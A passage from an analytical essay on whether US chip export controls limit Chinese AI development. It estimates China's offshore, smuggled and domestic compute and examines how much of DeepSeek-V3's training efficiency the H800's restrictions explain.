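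The offshore number is the weakest of the four. It comes from a simulation that combined guesses about individual sites, the largest being a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The simulation then scaled up the total to allow for unreported sites. A separate blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the possible range at 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a bound on what Chinese companies could be renting from the cloud, not a likely amount. The width of the range reflects how little cloud companies disclose.

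Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using offshore chips for large training runs. In a training run the chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use offshore chips this way, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed, and said that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

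If BIS refused every licence and no chips shipped, China's supply would drop from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Under the earlier formula, a one-time loss of this size would add just under three months to the lag, assuming efficiency triples and the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold each year.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the compute physically in China.

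Epoch AI began with alleged smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many other cases surely go undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It also estimated the size of the resale market inside China from reports about vendors. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the case-based approach and 700,000 from the resale approach. The two estimates overlap well, though both rely heavily on press reports.

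ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is consistent with this, but it is not independent evidence. ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the same estimate inspired Epoch AI's resale model. New cases can change the numbers considerably. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

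SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total could be well above a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's interval includes totals that high, and its count stops at the end of 2025, so the two estimates may not conflict.

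Nanos and colleagues support the claim with public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap exists because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only where it was first shipped. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The gap shows that servers are reaching China through third countries, but not that they contain restricted AI chips, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers.

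The stronger evidence is the price of the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade data. They average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and SemiAnalysis says only AI servers cost that much. The firm finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its full data to subscribers, and the public statistics alone are not enough to check the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

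*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports a similar but smaller discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

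### Chips made in China

Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Most of the remainder came from Alibaba's chip division T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin. Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia in September 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
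| H100-equivalents in 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed, trillion 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and only 6 per cent even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals most favourable to Huawei. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of an H100. But Huawei offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia, so Huawei's disadvantage is probably smaller in inference than in training. Epoch AI expects the real gap to be wider than these paper specifications suggest, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier.

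Huawei cannot easily get the high-bandwidth memory it needs, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, half use a slower kind of memory instead, and 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained by smuggling. Chinese factories supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000.

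Huawei also needs processors from a modern factory. Many of the processors in its 2025 flagship, the 910C, reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's process is also less reliable. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei has reduced each processor die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres.

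Smaller Chinese companies also report fast chips. Iluvatar CoreX has published its own benchmark results in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But total compute also depends on the number of chips, and by June 2025 Iluvatar had shipped about 53,000 in total, equivalent to fewer than 10,000 Nvidia H100s.

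Training a large model on Chinese chips is harder than running one. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after repeated technical failures, despite help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and accept higher costs when they can't.

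China's largest known AI data centres appear to be much smaller than the world's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three of the four AI buildings appeared to be operating, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total (90 per cent interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

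Seven per cent of Colossus 2 is still a lot of compute by the standards of earlier models. If the chips at Horinger ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do all the computation for DeepSeek-R1, including its base model V3, in about a day and a half. A site like this has easily enough compute to repeat the final training runs of early 2025. It is at a much greater disadvantage when competing with a laboratory that is using 14 times as much compute on the next model.

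### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls will eventually defeat themselves by creating a strong Chinese competitor to Nvidia. Chinese developers would otherwise buy mostly American chips, but the controls give Huawei customers, revenue and engineers who have to make its software work. Huawei's output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, and in September it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also help Huawei.

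One reply is that Huawei is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand. It already sells everything it can make, so more demand does not produce more chips until Chinese factories can supply more memory and processors. American controls on manufacturing equipment restrict both. Epoch AI thinks SMIC is unlikely to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade without the advanced lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. This reply depends on the equipment controls. The chip controls on their own probably do help Huawei, and the extra demand would matter much more if the equipment controls failed.

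The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It projected that Huawei's compute output would still fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

Epoch AI reaches a similar result by looking at memory. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But by then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about 100 to one, so if Huawei relied on Chinese-made memory, it would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

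In the long term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other. Its first Ascend chip with this design should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to release a stacked chip with much denser circuits. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

These replies are persuasive against the claim that Huawei will soon catch Nvidia, but to weaken the controls, China only needs enough chips for its own developers. Huawei's production for 2026 alone is nearly as large as all the Chinese-made compute that ChinaTalk counted that spring. Chinese developers' lag will therefore grow more slowly than it would if their chip supply were frozen. Even so, adding 880,000 H100-equivalents in a year to the 1.8 million already in China would increase its compute only about 1.5-fold,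 far below the 2.6-fold growth in AI computing capacity worldwide. If Huawei were the only large source of new chips, China would keep falling behind in compute.

### Are the controls the main limit?

China might have less compute than the United States even if Washington had never imposed export controls, partly because Chinese companies have less money to spend. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chips would also be a smaller constraint if Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong.

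There is good evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than the controls let them have. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall.

A shortage of buildings does not explain the gap either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that all Chinese data centres have a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. The American total is about 2.3 times the Chinese one, a much smaller lead than the United States has in AI compute. The comparison is rough, because these totals include ordinary data centres and published estimates of China's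 capacity differ fifteenfold.

The controls therefore do limit Chinese developers' compute. Without them, these developers would probably have considerably more, though they might still have less than American developers because their revenues are lower.

### The ratio of American to Chinese compute

On 27 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

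The American share has been rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share was larger by number of chips, at about 18 per cent of the world's total, but many of its chips are less powerful.

Counting chips by location leaves out of China's total the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the United States has three quarters of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, and China can use 2.8 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute is a little over five to one. ChinaTalk's range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million, puts the ratio between about eight to one and three to one. The largest estimates of offshore compute would reduce it further, especially since chips that Chinese companies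 rent in America should be subtracted from the American total.

A national ratio is only a rough guide to any one developer's position. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone holds about five million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. But Google also rents chips to others and runs services for billions of people, so only part of this compute goes into its own models. Chinese compute is likewise split among many companies and uses. If the leading developers' compute matched the national ratio, the earlier formula, with the same growth rates, would give a lag of about six and a half months at three to one and about a year at eight to one.

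## What DeepSeek-V3 saved and how much of it the chip limits explain

DeepSeek-V3 is still the standard example in this debate, although it is two years old and newer open models have long since overtaken it. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips with reduced link speeds that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, and reported a cost of under $6 million. Brookings and others took this as a sign that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. DeepSeek also described the model in unusual detail, which makes it possible to work out where the savings came from and which were related to the chip limits.

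### The training run

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on each token, a short fragment of text that is often a word or part of one. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which breaks down the cost as follows.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
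| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct the weights. That makes six operations per active parameter per token:

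6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, is the natural comparison because Meta also published its details. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025). The same rule gives at least 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 11 times as many as V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, also includes the operations that relate tokens to one another. It gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, a ratio of about ten.

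V3 still did better than Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek ran, and was competitive with the leading American models of the time:

| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
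| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

The size of the saving depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, another dense model, takes 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. V3 beat Qwen comfortably on most tests, so it was an efficient model, but much of the elevenfold saving against Llama reflects Meta's decision to build such a large dense model.

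### What the H800 lacked

Nvidia produced the H800 by weakening the H100 in two ways, as Zhao and colleagues describe. It cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses.

The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that matters for AI. During V3's training, each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, which DeepSeek put at 43.7 per cent of the theoretical maximum. That implies a maximum of 988 trillion, almost equal to the 989.5 trillion that *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives for an H100.

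The H800 cluster's connections between servers were not unusually slow either. DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand network cards, one per chip, each carrying about 50 gigabytes per second. Nvidia uses the same figure as its example for links between servers in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on training models like V3 on unrestricted chips. The export rules had slowed traffic inside each server, but V3's main bottleneck was traffic between servers.

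### Methods for coping with slow links

V3 is a mixture of experts. In 58 of its 61 layers, the parameters are divided into 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In each of these layers, a token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long on this communication as on computing.

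DeepSeek's main answer was a schedule called DualPipe, which overlaps computation with communication between chips. V3's layers are split across 16 successive groups of chips, and small batches of text pass through them as on an assembly line, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections to the model. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs one going forwards with one going backwards. While one batch's data is travelling, the chip computes on the other. Each chip has to hold two copies of its part of the model, but the second copy takes up little extra memory because the experts are spread across so many chips. The chips were still idle for about two seconds of every 20-second training step because the next batch had not reached them.

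Managing this traffic also takes up processor cores. An H800 has 132, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for sending, forwarding and receiving data. It wrote part of the code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to keep the communication from disturbing the computation on the other cores. Giving up 15 per cent of the cores is a large loss of computing capacity, and in its report DeepSeek asks chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job.

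DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Otherwise, a token's eight experts might sit on eight different servers, and it would have to be sent over the slow links eight times. V3 sends the token to each server only once, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside.

DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism was the method most directly connected to the export rules. Tensor parallelism splits every large multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results constantly. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink. To fit the model into memory without it, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed.

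DeepSeek's engineers chose slow links to save money before any export rule forced them to. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster of 10,000 A100s they built in 2021, the year before the first controls. They bought a cheaper version of the chip and put one network card in each server, where Nvidia's standard server had nine. Each chip ran at about 83 per cent of the speed of one in the standard server, but the whole cluster cost about half as much. They made up for the weak links with software that overlapped communication and computation, and by 2024 many of the same people were applying that idea to V3.

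### Methods that save compute or memory on any chip

The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of V3's saving in operations. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. The model can therefore store knowledge in 671 billion parameters while using only 37 billion of them to process each token.

A router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, though the score on general knowledge fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

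Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when the model is running. Attention lets a model look back at earlier tokens, and the chip has to keep a set of numbers in memory for each of those tokens. MLA stores a compressed version, with 576 two-byte numbers in each of the 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. MLA lets DeepSeek serve more users per chip, but it explains little of the $5.6 million, which is a training cost.

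Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 during training halves the memory they take up and could in theory double the speed of the main calculations. It also risks inaccuracy, because 8 bits cover such a narrow range that one unusually large value can force all the values scaled with it to be rounded coarsely. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a large value affected only its own group. It also found that the chips added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so it had them move the running totals to more precise storage at short intervals. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the level in 16-bit training.

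That imprecision affects all of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, and not just the export version. But 8-bit numbers also help with slow links, because they halve the data sent to the experts for each token.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. This adds a little work to training but produces a better model. In a trial on a different model, which had 229 billion parameters, the score on a programming test rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the score for general knowledge fell by about a point. The component that predicts the additional token can also draft a second token when the model answers a user. The draft is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

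### What existed before the controls

| Method | Work before October 2022 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping communication and computation | Assembly-line schedules (2018), two-way versions (2021) | A schedule with almost no waiting (2023), DualPipe (2024) |
| Cores reserved for communication | Assigning fixed jobs to groups of threads (2014) | V3's communication code (2024) |
| Limits on machines per token | Spreading experts over many chips (by 2021) | A limit per device in DeepSeek-V2, and per server in V3 (2024) |
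| Mixture of experts | Original idea (early 1990s), large language models (by 2021) | Many small experts and the adjustable bonus (2024) |
| Smaller attention memory | Sharing the stored numbers within a layer (2019) | MLA, in DeepSeek-V2 (2024) |
| Low-precision training | Mixed 16-bit training (2017), 8-bit formats (2022) | Scaling in small groups (2024) |
| Multi-token prediction | None that DeepSeek cites | Published by Meta researchers (2024), then adapted by DeepSeek |

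For nearly every method, the general idea predates the controls, though DeepSeek's version came after them. The dates alone can't show that the controls prompted those versions, because DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and everything it has made under that name came after the controls. They do rule out scarcity in China having produced these techniques from scratch. Multi-token prediction also came after the controls, but it came from Meta, which could buy as many H100s as it could afford.

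The best argument on the other side is that well-supplied companies had left several of these ideas unused. In *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia attributes DeepSeek's success to shrewd hardware purchases, in-house expertise and many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough. But it also argues that outside constraints encouraged innovation in areas that richer companies had neglected.

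Some evidence supports this. Nvidia's software already allowed 8-bit training, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had used it before V3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for its largest model and stayed with a dense design. It is much harder to tell what the closed American laboratories had neglected, because they publish so little. For example, An and colleagues thought GPT-4 was already a mixture of experts.

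### The same model on unrestricted H100s

Nvidia's engineers ran an approximate version of this experiment for their 2026 report, tuning their own training software to run V3 on 1,024 H100s with NVLink at full speed. Communication between servers still took 40 to 60 per cent of training time before they optimised it, about the same proportion as DeepSeek had faced on H800s.

They also settled on much the same remedies as DeepSeek. They used DeepEP, DeepSeek's published communication code, and reserved 20 cores on each chip for it, as DeepSeek had. This cut communication between experts to between 30 and 40 per cent of the time. A schedule modelled on DualPipe, which overlaps communication with computation, then reduced it to less than 5 per cent. Nvidia's report calls this overlap essential on H100s. The tuned system reached 368 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with DeepSeek's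 432 trillion on H800s. The two clusters differed in size and settings, so these figures don't show that H800s are better, but they give little sign of a large penalty from the slower NVLink.

Limiting how many servers each token can be sent to would probably have helped even more on H100s. The limit replaces traffic between servers with traffic inside them, and on an H100 the links inside a server (NVLink) are about nine times as fast as the links between servers, compared with four times on an H800. DeepSeek calculated that its H800s could have handled up to 13 experts per token without adding communication overhead. V3 uses eight, so the H800's slower NVLink did not limit this part of the design.

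H100s would have made a difference to DeepSeek's use of tensor parallelism. Nvidia used a small amount of it on H100s, splitting the attention calculations between two chips to save memory. DeepSeek might have done the same and spared its engineers some effort. That is a fairly small change for a model whose efficiency is attributed to export controls.

If DeepSeek had not hidden the communication, pre-training would have taken roughly twice as long and cost nearly $11 million. Meta's H100s ran at 38 to 43 per cent of their maximum speed while training Llama 3, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), so at V3's rental price the 405B run would have cost about $50 million. Most of the cost difference between the two models therefore comes from V3 using fewer operations per token, which would have been just as useful on any other chip. Without the communication methods, the mixture of experts would have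 lost half of its advantage, and it would have lost a similar share on H100s.

The communication methods matter less on newer hardware. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips directly by NVLink, so all 64 chips that hold V3's experts can exchange data at high speed. Nvidia trained V3 on this system at 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip without overlapping communication with computation. A developer that could buy enough of these machines would have much less reason to invent DualPipe, though it would still want the mixture of experts, 8-bit training and MLA.

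### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The figure estimates what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by $2 per hour. At the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu used for other Chinese developers, the figure would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data", but many news reports compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

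The same technical report describes some of the missing experiments. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training, the balancing method and multi-token prediction by training pairs of models, one with the technique and one without, at two sizes. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, these runs together took roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a fifth as many as V3 itself. These are only the comparisons that DeepSeek published. If the final run used between 12 and 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, as at MiniMax and Zhipu, all of that compute would have cost around $25 million to $45 million.

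The figure excludes salaries and the training of two other models that V3 drew on. DeepSeek first showed that the attention and expert designs worked in V2, and it used answers from an early version of its R1 reasoning model in V3's post-training.

DeepSeek also needed a cluster to train on. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, January 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, including H100s, H800s and H20s, and puts their cost at around $1 billion. At that average price of $20,000 per chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $40 million, and DeepSeek's own estimates suggest about $9 million more for the network. Only part of this cost should be attributed to V3, because a company can use the same chips for many models. But a developer that wants to repeat what DeepSeek did must still own or rent a similar cluster.

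### Are the figures believable?

DeepSeek's published numbers are at least consistent with each other, and they can be explained without the banned chips that some readers suspected it had secretly used. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 386 trillion operations per second per chip, almost exactly the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues later reported using the same counting method. This is about 39 per cent of an H800's maximum speed, which is ordinary.

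NSDPI, a Virginia institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025). It calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s, and it found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. However, it could not confirm which chips DeepSeek had used. Settling the question would require buying the chips and repeating the work, which the institute considered slow and expensive.

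As Amodei points out, nobody outside the company can check the number of training tokens either. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but that doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek trained on twice as many tokens as it said, the compute and the cost would be double the reported figures. Nvidia's results on H100s make the reported speed more credible, but they don't help verify the token count.

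### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's cost figure for the sake of argument and denied that it was remarkable. The argument runs as follows.

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to 12 months before Amodei was writing. A model of equal quality should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much.
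3. V3 was weaker than the best American models, by an amount that Amodei put at a factor of two in training cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models, even if nothing unusual had happened.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth as much and was slightly behind the trend. Amodei called V3 "on-trend at best" but praised its engineering, especially its handling of attention memory and its use of a mixture of experts. On his account, V3 was novel because a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

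Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, had publicly called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier, and did not disclose what Sonnet cost. His conclusion also depends on the assumed trend. With a threefold yearly improvement, Sonnet should have cost 4.6 to 6 times as much as V3, which is roughly the ratio if Sonnet cost $30 million. With the 1.68-fold improvement that Amodei's own team estimated in 2020, Sonnet should have cost only about three times as much, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Most recent estimates are threefold or higher, so V3 was probably close to the trend if Sonnet is a fair comparison.

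Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a very different estimate. V3 came out five months later and outscored Llama on most tests with an eleventh of the training compute, a pace that would amount to about a 300-fold improvement a year. That is implausibly fast for the whole field. More likely, Llama used far more compute than a model of its quality needed, as one of Scher's readers suspected. The trend is hard to measure because the companies with more efficient American models keep their training compute secret.

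ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* also found V3's lower compute unsurprising, for much the same reason. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the controls caused the saving. American companies with plenty of chips had been cutting their costs at about the same rate, so a shortage is not needed to explain DeepSeek's saving. DeepSeek might still have cut its costs more slowly without the controls, but one model is not enough evidence to tell.

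### How short of chips DeepSeek was

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Amodei disagreed. He said that if DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, as reported, it had a third to a half as many as the major American AI companies, and the controls "were not the main factor" behind its innovations. He expected the gap in chips to grow considerably with the next generation of clusters.

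These positions conflict less than they seem to. V3's training cluster was only 4 per cent of the reported 50,000 chips, so a company with that many could train such a model without being especially short of compute. But Liang's company also wanted to train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The reported total also included H20s, which are poor chips for pre-training, and Amodei could not be certain the figure was accurate.

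DeepSeek's papers contain one clear sign that the number of chips was a limit. Zhao and colleagues designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but they say they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the policies, though American export controls are the obvious candidate. At V3's efficiency, a full network could have performed about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the same two months. That is about 70 per cent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek would have used it on a much more efficient design.

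## Whether a shortage of chips produces efficiency innovations

V3 alone cannot show whether scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive, because nobody knows what the same engineers would have built with all the chips they wanted. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea economists now call induced innovation. Hicks was mainly concerned with labour, where rising wages give firms a reason to develop machines that replace workers. The theory predicts that if export controls make chips more expensive, Chinese developers will invent methods that need less compute.

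Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which gives a rough idea of how much more expensive chips have become there. A Chinese company that buys at those prices saves up to twice as much as an American one for each chip it doesn't need. But American developers spend much more on compute, so they also have good reason to look for savings. Cutting compute by a tenth would have saved OpenAI about $900 million on research and development in 2025, and Zhipu about $22 million in the year to June 2025.

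The claim that the controls backfire through induced innovation needs three premises.

1. The shortage makes Chinese developers put more effort into saving compute than they otherwise would.
2. The extra effort produces methods that nobody would have found as soon without it.
3. Those methods are worth more to Chinese developers than what the shortage costs them in smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

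Evidence of clever Chinese engineering is mostly relevant to the first two. Chinese developers could invent a lot because of the controls and still be worse off than if they'd had more chips.

### The argument and RAND's replies

In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings argued that engineers who can solve a problem by adding chips are under less pressure to use them well. Chinese engineers did not have that option, it said, so they were innovating "in ways that their computing-rich American counterparts are not". It also predicted that once China can make leading chips of its own, it will have both plentiful compute and the efficient methods it developed in the meantime.

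A profit-seeking laboratory may leave easy savings unused because engineers, like chips, are scarce. If it is racing towards a new capability, it may sensibly put its best people on that instead of on cutting costs. The slow adoption of 8-bit training, which Nvidia's software supported well before DeepSeek used it for V3, fits this explanation.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had made a related argument about the Chinese internet company Tencent. In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion parameters for each token and did better than Llama 3.1 on several tests. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, which understates Tencent's handicap. RAND puts the H20's computing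 performance at less than a sixth of the H100's. The H20 does have more memory than the usual H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, which spared Tencent one common workaround.

Most of the tools Tencent used came from American companies. Google introduced the 16-bit number format, Microsoft wrote the software that splits a model across many chips, and Nvidia supplied the technique that lets chips in different servers exchange data directly. Hunyuan-Large is therefore good evidence that a skilled team can train a strong model on weak chips, but not that weak chips lead to new methods. Gupta and colleagues also compare Chinese companies with American university laboratories, which rely on similar tricks because they cannot get good chips either. If the comparison holds, a lack of money affects engineers in much the same way as an export ban.

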